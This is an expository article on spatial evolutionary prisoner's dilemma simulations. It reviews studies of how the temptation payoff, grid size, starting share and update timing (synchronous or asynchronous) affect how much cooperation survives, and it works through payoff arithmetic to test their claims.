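The pattern inside the window keeps changing, but the share of cooperators on a large grid stays nearly constant. Without self-interaction, Nowak reports a share very close to 0.30 for most starting patterns. With self-interaction, Nowak and Sigmund report about 0.32, and May reports 0.318.

The figure of 0.318 comes from a rough calculation for the pattern that grows from one defector. Suppose that after t rounds the defectors form a closed square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. After i more rounds the corners have moved out by i cells, so the whole structure fits in a square with sides of 2t + 1 + 2i. The sides have meanwhile moved in by i cells. This leaves a gap in each side that is about 2i cells deep and 2t + 1 − 2i cells wide, and cooperators fill it. The share of cooperators in the structure is therefore about

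4(2i)(2t + 1 − 2i) / (2t + 1 + 2i)²

Write s for i/t, which runs from 0 at one closed square to 1 at the next. When t is large, the share becomes 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². It is zero at each closed square and reaches a peak of one half when s = 1/3. Its average over the whole interval is

4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318

The calculation ignores defectors inside the gaps and cooperators elsewhere in the structure. May writes that it matches the simulated growth of a single defector much better than he and Nowak expected, and that they do not know why it also works for irregular patterns. The calculation uses only the advance of corners and the retreat of sides, which happen in both versions of the game, so it cannot explain why the share is slightly lower without self-interaction. A plausible reason is that 2×2 blocks survive when self-interaction is included.

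In *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017) simulated the version with self-interaction on wrapped grids, starting from random patterns. They discarded the first 1,000 rounds and averaged over up to 20,000 more. The share of cooperators dropped sharply at T = 9/5, from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3, which agrees with the formula. Individual runs varied much more above 9/5 than below it, but the variation shrank as the grids grew from 20×20 to 100×100, so the share is steady on large grids but can stray far from that value on small ones.

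The sizes of defector clusters also changed at 9/5. On a 100×100 grid just below this threshold, the most common size was about ten cells, and almost no clusters had more than a hundred. Just above it, the distribution had a long tail of much larger clusters, and the grid changed substantially within a few rounds.

### Are the patterns really fractal?

Kolotev and colleagues also measured the dimension of the boundary between cooperators and defectors. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, while a boundary so crinkled that it fills the plane has a dimension of 2. One way to measure the dimension is to cover the boundary with boxes and count how many are needed as the boxes shrink. On grids with sides of up to 1,000 cells, the measured dimension rose towards 2, and Kolotev and colleagues concluded that the boundary is a random fractal that fills the plane.

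Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, also measured a dimension of 2 but drew the opposite conclusion, that the pattern is not fractal. It can look fractal on a 99×99 grid, but on a 999×999 grid it consists of clusters of roughly the same size, with no similar structure at larger scales.

Alfaro and Sanjuán's interpretation fits the evidence better. If clusters have a typical size, a grid with four times the area has about four times as much boundary, and the measured dimension will approach 2 even if the pattern is not fractal. Kolotev and colleagues found that the length of the boundary grew with the area of the grid at all nine values of T they tested, from 1.19 to 1.81, so this scaling does not distinguish the turbulent range from the quieter patterns below it. The objection applies to patterns that already fill a grid. Growth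 from a single defector, where the closed square returns each time the number of rounds doubles, could still be fractal.

### In what sense is this chaos?

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules but is still unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. May calls this sensitivity to initial conditions the defining characteristic of chaos. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical histories move apart.

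That measure does not carry over directly to a grid of cooperators and defectors. Aydogmus explains that a cell has only two possible states, so it cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest possible change is to switch one player's strategy.

Alfaro and Sanjuán therefore ran pairs of simulations that differed by one randomly chosen player and counted the cells that differed between the two grids, a number called the Hamming distance. They divided it by the number of differing cells expected between two unrelated patterns with the same share of cooperators. If that share is p, unrelated patterns differ in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of their cells, or about 43% when p is 0.318.

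With self-interaction, the result was close to 1 when T was between 1.8 and 2, so changing a single player eventually produced a completely different pattern. At other values of T, the result was at or near zero. Both grids had the same share of cooperators, so sensitivity to the start affects where the cooperators are but not how many there are, at least on large grids.

The difference spread steadily, taking about 0.56 rounds per cell of the grid's side to reach most of its final level, or roughly 560 rounds on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Alfaro and Sanjuán consider this close to the maximum speed, since a change in one cell can affect cells two steps away in the next round. But a change that starts near the middle has to travel only half the grid's width, so the measurement fits a speed closer to one cell per round.

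Changing one player is not always enough to detect chaos. Aydogmus measured separately whether a tiny difference grows on average in one round and whether a difference is still there much later. He used the von Neumann neighbourhood on 50×50 grids and varied S as well as T. For some payoffs, small differences died out but larger ones persisted, so a test that changed very few players could miss the chaos. For others, differences grew at first and later disappeared. The boundaries between these outcomes lay close to payoff ties of the kind that separate the cases above, and they shifted with the initial share of cooperators. His thresholds do not apply to a grid with eight neighbours, but the distinction between short-lived and lasting chaos still applies.

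### How long does it take to repeat?

Each cell in a finite grid has two possible states, so the number of patterns is limited and one must eventually recur. Because the rule is deterministic, the same sequence of patterns will then follow. The population therefore ends in a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle.

Wu, Fu and Wang (2022) prove in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* that patterns on any finite network eventually cycle, except at values of T that allow ties. The exception matters only if players break ties at random, because any fixed tie-breaking rule also leads to a cycle. Nowak had already noted in his book that patterns eventually cycle, adding that the wait could exceed the lifetime of the universe. A 99×99 grid has 2⁹⁸⁰¹ possible patterns, a number with 2,951 digits.

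In simulations, the wait grows quickly with grid size. All the runs below used values of T inside the turbulent window. Wiederien and Udwadia used wrapped grids without self-interaction, while Wu and colleagues used grids with edges and included self-interaction.

| Grid | Starting pattern | Rounds before the final pattern or cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19×19 | One defector | 24 | Wiederien and Udwadia |
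| 29×29 | One defector | 111 | Wiederien and Udwadia |
| 59×59 | One defector | 2,437 | Wiederien and Udwadia |
| 29×29 | Random, 10% defectors | Typically 25,000 to 30,000 | Wiederien and Udwadia |
| 20×20 | Random | Hundreds to thousands | Wu and colleagues |
| 30×30 | Random | Millions to tens of millions | Wu and colleagues |
| 40×40 | Random | No cycle found in 100 million | Wu and colleagues |
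| 99×99 | One defector | 1,016,833,950 | Wu and colleagues |

With self-interaction, T = 1.751 lies just below the window, and even a 400×400 grid reached a cycle within tens to thousands of rounds. At this value, cooperators form large stable regions, and only players along the thin lines of defectors between them keep switching.

The last row of the table is the kaleidoscope from the 1992 paper. After just over a billion rounds it entered a cycle of four patterns, in which sixteen clusters of six cooperators rotate among defectors. The symmetrical start probably shortened the wait, although Wu and colleagues attribute the long wait to it. In a symmetrical pattern on a 99×99 grid, only 1,275 cells can vary independently, because the others are mirror images of them. That number is between the 900 cells of the random 30×30 grids and the 1,600 cells of the random 40×40 grids, and the kaleidoscope's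 waiting time is consistent with that position. An irregular start on the same 99×99 grid would probably take far longer to enter a cycle.

Collisions between clusters seem to cause much of the delay in settling. Wu and colleagues started a 400×400 grid with only 5% cooperators. In one run, the grid reached a cycle by the fourth round, with three clusters of cooperators rotating too far apart to meet.

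### Endings without warning

The share of cooperators gives little sign that a cycle is near. In one of Wiederien and Udwadia's runs on a 20×20 grid with self-interaction and T = 1.85, the share of defectors fluctuated around 69% for thousands of rounds, then suddenly fell, and the grid reached full cooperation after 11,633 rounds. Another run with the same settings settled after 1,757 rounds into a cycle in which eleven cooperators moved together around the torus, returning to the same place every 20 rounds.

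Small differences in the starting pattern can also change how a simulation ends. Wiederien and Udwadia placed two defectors in a line on a 29×29 grid without self-interaction and varied the number of cooperators between them. For temptation values between 8/5 and 5/3, a gap of one cooperator led to full defection, a gap of two led to a cycle of 468 rounds, and a gap of four led to a cycle of 62. They conclude that none of their simulations was truly chaotic, since all of them eventually settled.

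Wu and colleagues use the same fact to criticise the 0.318 estimate. In the kaleidoscope's final cycle, 96 of the 9,801 players cooperate, a share of just under 0.01. They argue that a true equilibrium share should come from the final cycle, and that Nowak and May's averages over 300 or 2,000 rounds came from a temporary phase. This is correct for a small grid that runs long enough. But on a grid of a few thousand players or more, the temporary phase can outlast any simulation, and 0.318 describes the share of cooperators during that phase.

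## How much cooperation survives from a random start?

Most simulations start from a random pattern rather than a chosen one like those described so far. Each player initially cooperates with a fixed probability, often one half. The first few rounds destroy most small groups of cooperators, and the rest of the run depends on the groups that survive. On a grid with eight neighbours, cooperators usually end up as a large majority when T is below 8/5 and as about 30% of players when T is between 8/5 and 5/3. Above 5/3, their final share can be almost zero or nearly a quarter, depending on how many there were at the start.

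### Why the level moves in steps

The final share of cooperators does not change smoothly as T rises, because the ranking of players can change at only ten values of T between 1 and 2:

8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4

At each of these break points, a defector with a certain number of cooperating neighbours begins to earn more than a cooperator with a larger number. A defector with seven overtakes a cooperator with eight at 8/7, and a defector with four overtakes a cooperator with seven at 7/4.

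Segovia-Martin scanned this range in a study published in January 2026, using the weak game on two networks of 10,000 players. One was a wrapped 100×100 grid with the Moore neighbourhood. The other was a random regular graph, which also gives each player eight neighbours but links players at random, so two neighbours of the same player are rarely neighbours of each other. Each player began as a cooperator with probability one half, and all players updated at once for 100 steps. The table gives the final share of cooperators, averaged over 1,000 runs for each value of T.

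| T between | Cooperators on the grid | Cooperators on the random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8/7 | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| 8/7 and 7/6 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 5/4 and 4/3 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 4/3 and 7/5 | 87.3% | 20.7% |
| 7/5 and 3/2 | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 3/2 and 8/5 | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| 8/5 and 5/3 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 5/3 and 7/4 | 0.022% | 0.4% |
| 7/4 and 2 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

Segovia-Martin tried 24 values of T. The four between 7/4 and 2 gave identical results, and so did the three between 5/3 and 7/4. Fresh starting patterns would have produced small differences, so the simulations must have reused the same 1,000 patterns at each T. The table leaves out eight of the 24 values because they fall exactly on a ratio of whole numbers, where ties affect the outcome. At T = 1.4, for example, the grid ended with 82.4% cooperators, fewer than at the values of T on either side. Roca and colleagues found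 a similar outlier there.

Cooperation can increase with temptation. On the grid, the share of cooperators rises from 88.2% to 90.3% between the second and third rows of the table. Roca and colleagues found similar rises and falls. They explain that different local arrangements of players earn the most each time the payoffs cross a boundary.

A variant of the game shows what happens when the payoffs stop being whole numbers. Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021), in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games*, added a term to each player's total that equals the average result of one more game, against a random member of the population. If f is the current share of cooperators, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n + f, and a defector with n earns (n + f)T. The break point at 8/5 then becomes

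T = (8 + f)/(5 + f)

The value on the right falls as f rises, so the break point now depends on the share of cooperators. At T = 1.54, a high share puts the break point below T, and defectors gain. Their gains lower f, which raises the break point, and it equals T when f is about 0.56. In the simulations, the share of cooperators fell gradually from 0.74 at T = 1.52 to 0.30 at T = 1.57, whereas the ordinary game has a sudden drop at T = 8/5.

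### From lines of defectors to islands of cooperators

When T is below 8/5, clusters that survive the first rounds grow until they meet, and most of the remaining defectors sit in the seams between them. A band of defectors between two regions of cooperators loses one row on each side per round. If the band has an even number of rows, it disappears. If it has an odd number, it shrinks to a single line, which has these payoffs:

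```
8    8    8    8    8     cooperators
5    5    5    5    5     cooperators
6T   6T   6T   6T   6T    defectors
5    5    5    5    5     cooperators
8    8    8    8    8     cooperators
```

Each defector in the line has six cooperating neighbours. It earns 6T, more than any cooperator it touches, so it keeps defecting. The cooperators beside the line also touch cooperators in the next row out, which each earn 8, so they keep cooperating as long as 6T is less than 8, which means T is below 4/3.

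When T is above 4/3, the cooperators on both sides of the line defect, and the line becomes three rows wide. The outer defectors then earn 3T, less than the 5 earned by the cooperators opposite, so they switch back. The line therefore alternates between one row and three. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that once T passes 7/5, three defectors at a region's corner keep defecting. The corner defector then earns 5T, more than the 7 earned by the cooperator diagonally opposite.

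These counts match the patterns in Segovia-Martin's simulations. At T = 1, thin lines of defectors ran through a grid of mostly cooperators. At T = 1.4, the lines were thicker and joined into a network across the grid. The cooperators still usually formed one connected cluster up to T = 1.55, because regions on either side of a line can touch through gaps or where the line runs diagonally.

Between 8/5 and 5/3, constant turnover replaces the network, because defectors win at corners and cooperators win along straight sides. Antonov and colleagues found that every player in this window switched strategy at least once after the population had settled, while outside it some players never switched. Segovia-Martin's runs in the window ended with an average of 65 clusters of cooperators, none of which was the same as one step earlier.

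Above 5/3, straight fronts no longer move, and the only cooperators left are in frozen islands.

### What the islands look like on the grid

In Segovia-Martin's runs with T between 5/3 and 7/4, cooperators made up 0.022% of the grid at the end on average, or 2.2 players out of 10,000. The smallest cluster that survives has nine players. The runs averaged 0.226 stable clusters each, which is about one block of nine or ten cells in every four or five runs, so at least 77% of the runs ended with no cooperators.

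All the surviving clusters were full rectangles, about 77% of them 3×3 blocks and 19% of them 3×4 blocks. Clusters don't keep slanting edges, because these fill in even at values of T where straight edges do not move. A defector on a diagonal front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, while one of those neighbours has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7. The defector switches if 3T is less than 7, so diagonal fronts advance when T is below 7/3. Antonov and colleagues give the same limit and note that a slanting front becomes straight within a few steps.

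Nearly all the surviving blocks must have taken shape in the first few rounds, as the players around them switched strategies. A random pattern with 50% cooperators contains an all-cooperator 3×3 square at one position in 512, or about 20 on a grid of 10,000 cells. But about half of the cells around each square are also cooperators, and these extra cooperators can destroy a block when T is above 8/5. A block surrounded only by defectors at the start would be safe, but it requires 25 cells to have exactly the right strategies, so the expected number is 10,000/2²⁵, or about 0.0003 per run.

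Raising T past 7/4 cut the number of blocks from 226 to 50 per 1,000 runs. Suppose a large block of cooperators is missing one corner. The defector in the gap has three cooperating neighbours in the block, one of which earns 7. If a stray cooperator outside the block also touches the defector, the defector earns 4T. When T is below 7/4, this is less than 7 and the gap can still fill. When T is above 7/4, the defector earns more than 7, so it stays and may convert its neighbours.

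Cooperation drops by more than three quarters at T = 7/4 and then stays the same up to T = 1.95, contrary to Segovia-Martin's description of a slight decline as T approaches 2.

### Stars on a random graph

Blocks cannot form on a random regular graph, which has almost no groups of players who are all linked to one another. Cooperation there collapses at a much lower T, falling from 91.7% just above T = 1 to 19% just below 3/2, and then to 0.3%. The break points are the same as on the grid because they depend only on the number of neighbours.

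The survivors at high T are mostly stars. A star consists of one cooperator, the hub, and its eight neighbours, the leaves, who all cooperate. To see why it lasts, suppose that everyone else defects and that no outside player touches more than one leaf:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 8 | 8 |
| Leaf | 1 | 1 |
| Defector next to a leaf | 1 | T |

The hub touches only cooperators, so it cannot change. A leaf earns 1, but it copies the hub, which earns 8, and so keeps cooperating as long as T is below 8. A defector next to a leaf earns T, which is more than the leaf earns, so it keeps defecting. The star is therefore frozen for every T between 1 and 8, while an isolated 3×3 block is frozen only for T between 5/3 and 8/3.

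Stars and 3×3 blocks both consist of one cooperator and all of its neighbours. Segovia-Martin hypothesises that, at high T on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the most common surviving cluster will contain a cooperator with no defecting neighbours.

Stars also form more easily than blocks. Suppose only three cooperators, in a row, remain in one part of the graph. The middle one earns 2, and its six defecting neighbours earn T each. If T is below 2, all six copy the middle player and complete the star in one round. With four cooperators in a row, the defectors around both middle players convert in the same way, which gives two linked hubs with fourteen leaves in total. These two shapes made up more than 80% of the stable clusters on the random graph between T = 1.65 and 1.95. On the grid, three connected cooperators always die out.

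With T between 7/4 and 2, the random graph averaged 2.8 stable clusters per run and the grid averaged 0.05. At T = 2, the middle cooperator in a row of three earns exactly as much as the surrounding defectors, so the row neither grows nor shrinks. That explains why such rows suddenly appeared among the stable clusters in Segovia-Martin's results at T = 2.

Stray cooperators can stop a star from forming. A hub with m cooperating leaves converts a defecting neighbour that has q cooperating neighbours, the hub included, only if

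m > qT

Segovia-Martin states this inequality but misapplies it, writing that a hub with five cooperating leaves cannot beat a defector helped by one stray cooperator once T reaches 1.6. At T = 1.6 that defector has q = 2 and earns 3.2, while the hub earns 5. The defector would need three stray cooperators to beat the hub, which would raise its payoff to 6.4.

Segovia-Martin also writes that stars become harder to complete as T rises, which lowers cooperation. But the number of stable clusters on the random graph rose from 0.3 per run at T = 1.55 to 2.8 at T = 1.8, probably because stray cooperators disappear sooner at higher T, which leaves the remaining groups undisturbed.

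### Do clusters fail to form or fail to grow?

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse on the grid "kinetic rather than critical". By this account, rectangles of cooperators can still grow as T approaches 5/3, but the other shapes that would have seeded cooperation stop expanding, leaving too few clusters to fill the grid.

The table above shows cooperation collapsing twice, at T = 8/5 and at T = 5/3. It can't weaken gradually between these values, because every T in that interval gives the same history. Kolotev and colleagues make a similar point about these transitions in general. In an ordinary phase transition, a system's behaviour changes as it approaches the critical value, but in this model, moving T closer to the critical value within an interval changes nothing.

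The share of cooperators falls from 20.9% to 0.022% at 5/3, mostly because blocks of cooperators can no longer grow. Roughly a fifth of the runs above 5/3 still contained a block. If those blocks had spread and settled at the 30% typical of the turbulent window, the average would have been about 6%. The shortage of blocks therefore accounts for a drop by a factor of three or four, and their inability to grow accounts for a further factor of more than 200. Segovia-Martin's conditions for a 3×3 block put the end of growth at exactly 5/3. Above that point, the formation of clusters determines the tiny amount of cooperation that remains.

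The claim has more support at 8/5, since 3×3 blocks still grow on both sides of the threshold. The main change there is that turnover begins, which keeps cooperators to about 30% in long simulations. Antonov and colleagues found this level on 400×400 grids after discarding the first 10,000 rounds. Segovia-Martin's runs ended lower, at 20.9%.

The clusters may still have been growing at step 99, which is how Segovia-Martin interprets the many changing clusters. Alternatively, cooperators may have died out in some runs and reached their usual level in the others. If 30% of the runs had no cooperators and the other 70% had 30% cooperators each, the average would be 21%, with a standard deviation between runs of 13.7 percentage points. Segovia-Martin reports 14.0. With the same split, the average of 64.6 clusters would imply a standard deviation of about 42, close to the reported 43.3.

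Longer runs would show which explanation is right. The average will climb to about 30% if the clusters were still growing, whereas it will stay near 21% if the second explanation is right, because runs without cooperators can never recover. The share of cooperators in each run at step 99 would also distinguish the two explanations, since under the second, some runs would be at zero and others near 30%, with few in between.

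If the second explanation is right, Segovia-Martin's account is partly correct at 8/5. Just below that value, cooperation averaged 88.3% across runs with a standard deviation of only 7 percentage points, so at most six runs in 1,000 could have ended without cooperators. A rise in that share from under 1% to about 30% would mean that far fewer groups survive the first rounds once T passes 8/5. Even so, turnover would account for most of the fall in average cooperation from 88% to 30%, and the runs without cooperators for the rest.

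### Run length and grid size

Outside the turbulent window, 100 steps are usually enough on a grid of this size. When T is below 3/2, an isolated block of cooperators grows by one row on every side each round, so a single 3×3 block covers a 100×100 grid in 49 rounds. Kitts and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500 rounds and again for up to 10,000, and got identical results.

Hauert limited his runs to 48 rounds so that the edges of the grid would have little effect. A strategy needs about 25 rounds to cross a 51×51 grid, so he let each population settle for 24 rounds and averaged over the next 24. He acknowledges that this overstates the share of the rarer strategy. Roca and colleagues, who ran their simulations for 10,000 rounds, reject his reasoning. They argue that clusters near a threshold may need a long time to fill the grid, so stopping early adds an error of unknown size.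 They think grid size matters mainly because a larger grid is more likely to contain a favourable arrangement at the start, so size effects should be tested with a larger grid.

Segovia-Martin's figures suggest that this effect can be strong. If 30% of the runs in the turbulent window lost all their cooperators, and surviving groups of cooperators arise independently, then each run produced about 1.2 surviving groups on average. A 50×50 grid would average about 0.3 and lose all its cooperators in roughly three runs out of four. A 400×400 grid would average about 19, making extinction almost impossible, so given enough time it would end near 30% cooperation under either explanation.

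When T is above 5/3, a larger grid would make the runs more alike but would not raise the average, because the number of frozen blocks grows in proportion to the area. A grid of a million cells would contain about 23 blocks when T is between 5/3 and 7/4, instead of usually none and occasionally one.

Antonov and colleagues saw a related effect on small grids, where some random starts led to long-lived irregularities. These disappeared as the grid grew, and results on grids of up to 800×800 did not differ significantly from those at 400×400.

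### Why the starting share matters outside the window

Inside the turbulent window, the starting share of cooperators hardly affects the long-run level. Every player eventually switches strategy, and the balance between corners and straight sides determines that level. May writes that almost all starting conditions lead to this state. The exceptions are starts with so few cooperators that none survive the first rounds. Antonov and colleagues found that the long-run results no longer depended on the starting share once they discarded those runs.

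Outside the window, the pattern stops changing or only flickers, so it keeps traces of its first few rounds. When T is below 8/5, at least one group of cooperators has to survive and grow. Roca and colleagues note that a 2×3 rectangle is enough. They found that the border between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting populations was in the same place whether one third, one half or two thirds of the players cooperated at the start. On a grid of 10,000 players, all three starts supply plenty of small groups of cooperators.

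Second, when too many clusters of cooperators survive, they block one another's growth. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) studied the same rule with 10,000 players, mostly in a mild prisoner's dilemma on a grid where each player has four neighbours. They divide a typical run into an "enduring" period, when defectors wipe out most cooperators, and an "expanding" period, when the surviving clusters grow. Final cooperation was highest when about 15% of players cooperated at the start. With fewer, most runs ended in full defection. With 85%, many clusters survived the first period and then blocked one another, leaving lines of defectors between them.

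The seams described earlier may explain this, because two clusters can trap a line of defectors where they meet. A grid that fills from a few clusters therefore has less room for defectors than one that fills from many. Results with eight neighbours fit this pattern. Just below T = 3/2, Segovia-Martin's runs started with 50% cooperators and ended with 88%, while those of Antonov and colleagues started with 90% and ended with about 74%.

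When T is above 5/3, the effect reverses and becomes much larger. No cluster can spread along a straight front, so the final share of cooperators depends on how many survive the first rounds. Segovia-Martin found a final share of 0.022% from a start of 50% cooperators, with T just above 5/3. Antonov and colleagues found about 23%, a thousand times as much, from a start of 90%. With so many cooperators at the start, defectors spread outwards from scattered points, and the areas they don't reach become frozen rectangles of cooperators. Hauert warns that the slightest randomness would eliminate such clusters.

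Antonov and colleagues nevertheless describe the long-run level of cooperation as largely insensitive to the starting share, and Hauert concludes that initial differences hardly matter except where T is below 1 and S is below 0. The thousandfold gap above 5/3 contradicts both statements. *Evolutionary games on graphs* more accurately limits this independence from the starting share to the turbulent window. It also reports that, on grids of a million players, results varied far more from run to run when few players cooperated at the start, because compact groups are then so rare that the outcome depends on a handful of them.

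## Does cooperation survive if players do not all update at once?

The simulations described so far used synchronous updating, in which all players switch at once. Few real populations work like this. Asynchronous updating takes players one at a time in random order, so each player responds to a grid that earlier switches have changed. For most values of T, cooperators survive under either kind of updating. In the turbulent window, however, they last only if nearly everyone switches together. This window covers T between 8/5 and 5/3, or between 9/5 and 2 if players also play against themselves.

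### The experiment of 1993

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance questioned the use of synchronous updating, in which all players update at once. They ran one of Nowak and May's simulations with and without it. They placed one defector in the centre of a field of cooperators, on a 99×99 grid whose edges did not wrap around. As in the original, players also played against themselves. With synchronous updating, the grid showed the familiar symmetrical pattern after 217 generations.

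The asynchronous version divided time into steps so short that at most one player could update in each. That player copied the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, and the scores changed immediately. Each player updated once per generation on average, so the asynchronous and synchronous versions ran at the same pace. Within about a hundred generations, every player on the asynchronous grid was a defector.

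Huberman and Glance reported that when players update at different times, all of them end up defecting if the starting pattern contains at least one defector. They concluded that this cast doubt on the earlier findings about territory and cooperation, including the steady share of cooperators. They argued that social systems seldom have a global clock, and that people act at different times on information that may be late or wrong.

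### Why the front stalls

At T = 1.9 with self-interaction, which lies inside the turbulent window, a cooperator at the edge of a straight front earns 6 and an edge defector earns 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. With synchronous updating, all the edge defectors therefore switch together, and the cooperators advance one row.

With asynchronous updating, one of them switches first. These are the totals straight afterwards, with the new cooperator in the middle of the third row:

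```
9     9     9     9     9     9     9      cooperators, one row back
6     6     7     7     7     6     6      cooperators at the edge
5.7   5.7   7.6   4     7.6   5.7   5.7    the row that was switching
0     0     1.9   1.9   1.9   0     0      defectors, one row further out
```

The defectors on either side of the new cooperator now each have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.6. The best cooperator they can see earns 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator sees the same scores and goes back to defecting when its turn comes. Other defectors further along the edge may switch and revert in the same way, so the edge fluctuates but stays in place.

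The front keeps advancing if the defectors beside the new cooperator earn less than their highest-earning cooperating neighbour, because they then become cooperators too and the row fills sideways. The defectors earn 4T and that neighbour earns 7, so the condition is 4T < 7. Without self-interaction, the neighbour earns 6 and the condition is 4T < 6.

| A long straight front of cooperators advances when | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
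|---|---|---|
| Players do not play themselves | T < 5/3 | T < 3/2 |
| Players also play themselves | T < 2 | T < 7/4 |

Near the upper end of the asynchronous ranges, an advancing row of cooperators leaves gaps. When two growing stretches of the row meet, the last defector between them has five cooperating neighbours. It earns 5T, while its highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7, or 8 with self-interaction. The gap therefore fills only if T is below 7/5, or below 8/5 with self-interaction.

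Asynchronous updating stops cooperators from advancing along straight sides, but defectors can still advance at corners. At T = 1.9, a corner defector earns 9.5, more than any cooperator can, and the cooperators around it copy it as their turns come. Each one that switches sticks out into cooperating territory, so it has at least five cooperating neighbours and also earns 9.5 or more. By contrast, a player who switches to cooperation alone raises the payoffs of the defectors next to it.

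An isolated cluster of cooperators can still add a row at T = 1.9. The row starts near the end of one of the cluster's sides, where a defector has fewer cooperating neighbours. If two adjacent defectors there switch, the cooperator behind them earns 8, more than the next defector's 7.6, and the rest of the row can switch too. But if the row grows from both ends, it leaves a single defector in the middle that earns 9.5, and the cooperators around that defector start to defect.

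Huberman and Glance also tested asynchronous players who acted on out-of-date scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation in the end, and with delays of several generations the population took longer to settle. They did not give the levels of cooperation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The counts above may explain it. If scores are a generation old, a defector beside a new cooperator still appears to earn 5.7 and still sees a cooperator earning 6. It switches, and much of the row can follow before the score of 7.6 shows up. Synchronous updating has the same effect, because everyone acts on the scores of the previous round. However, Huberman and Glance cautioned that delayed asynchronous updating has complicated dynamics of its own and does not reduce to the synchronous case.

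### The reply of 1994

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied the following year. Huberman and Glance had tested the model in the turbulent window, but had not shown what happens at lower temptations. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May compared synchronous and asynchronous updating for T from 1 to 2, including cases where players sometimes copy a neighbour other than the best. According to Nowak and Sigmund, asynchronous updating led to the loss of cooperation in only a limited part of this range. When players always copied the best neighbour, cooperators and defectors coexisted at large T only with synchronous updating, but cooperators persisted in substantial regions with either kind of updating.

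The claim that a single defector is enough to end cooperation in Huberman and Glance's game is true only when the temptation, T, is high. At T = 1.2, a lone defector earns 9.6 and converts one neighbour. The two defectors then have seven cooperating neighbours each and earn 8.4. The cooperators next to them earn at most 8, so the defectors keep defecting. Those cooperators also have cooperating neighbours who earn 9, so they keep cooperating. The 99×99 grid therefore ends with 9,799 cooperators and two defectors.

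*Robustness and fragility* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), a chapter of an online textbook, reports a more recent replication with the same contrast. On an 81×81 grid with self-interaction and T = 1.85, cooperation persisted among about 32% of players under synchronous updating. When players updated one after another, with the order reshuffled each round, no cooperation survived. Cooperation was much more robust at T = 1.3. Starting from 25% cooperators, the long-run share was above 50% even when sequential updating was combined with three other changes that hurt cooperators: no self-interaction, a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, and a 5% chance that a player picks a strategy at random.

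The 1994 reply also defended synchronous updating as a description of nature, because in many species animals interact during one phase of the year and reproduce in another. Hauert similarly uses synchronous updating for populations with non-overlapping generations and asynchronous updating for those with overlapping generations. Huberman and Glance had accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction, but their objection is stronger for human societies, where people rarely reconsider their behaviour on the same day.

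### How many players must move together?

Most real populations probably fall between synchronous and one-at-a-time updating, with only some players updating in a given round. Saif and Gade, in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), let each player update with probability p in every round. Setting p = 1 gives synchronous updating, and p close to zero amounts to updating one player at a time. When they varied both p and T, with self-interaction, p affected the final state only for T between 1.8 and 2.

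They then ran simulations at T = 1.83, starting with 70% cooperators. For most values of p, the grid filled with defectors about as quickly as with one-at-a-time updating. Cooperators survived only when p was above a threshold, estimated at 0.868 for very large grids. At that threshold, the share of cooperators jumped from zero to a positive level instead of growing gradually.

The threshold means that cooperation collapses if more than about 13% of players miss each round. This agrees with a 1996 result by Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle, cited in *Robustness and fragility*, that about 15% of players out of step are enough to eliminate cooperation at T = 1.85. The two temptation values are equivalent because both lie inside the window.

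A few missed updates do so much damage because each one can turn several cooperators into defectors. Suppose a whole row of edge defectors switches to cooperation except for one, which misses the round. That defector now has five cooperating neighbours, three behind the old front and one on each side. It earns 5 × 1.83 = 9.15, more than any cooperator can, so all five will defect if they update in the next round. Cooperators can repair some of this damage by advancing elsewhere, but at p = 0.8 about one edge defector in five misses each round.

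Close to the threshold, a short simulation can be misleading. Cooperators and defectors could coexist for more than a million rounds before cooperation died out, and the average time before this collapse grew exponentially as p approached the point where coexistence became permanent. Saif and Gade checked that the jump was real by looking for hysteresis, which means that the state at a given p depends on whether p was raised or lowered to reach it. They kept at least 0.05% of players cooperating, so that cooperation could restart, and moved p up and down in small steps. The share of cooperators followed a different path in each direction.

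They also changed one player's strategy and tracked how far the difference spread. It spread widely above the threshold and disappeared below it, which they interpreted as a transition from chaotic to frozen behaviour. Part of this result is automatic, because if a grid ends with only defectors, a single added cooperator dies out at once and no difference can last.

### Evidence from other games and networks

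Hauert compared synchronous and asynchronous updating across the whole plane of S and T values and found surprisingly little difference, whether players on the grid had four neighbours or eight. Asynchronous updating smoothed out abrupt changes in the share of cooperators and tended to lower that share somewhat.

Hauert's survey provides good evidence for most games but none for the disputed range of T, because the values it sampled without self-interaction skip that range. In the weak game, the nearest values are 1.6, which gives an exact tie, and 1.8, where straight fronts no longer move under either kind of updating. The survey shows that the timing of updates rarely matters, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

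Grilo and Correia went further in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008), concluding that asynchronous updating usually increases cooperation. They complained that the 1994 reply presented its results as pictures of grids, which made the effect of timing hard to measure. Their simulations used 2,500 players on several kinds of network, with half cooperating at the start. In each round, each player updated with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 1. They also varied how strictly players copied the best neighbour, from always copying the best one to choosing neighbours in proportion to their scores.

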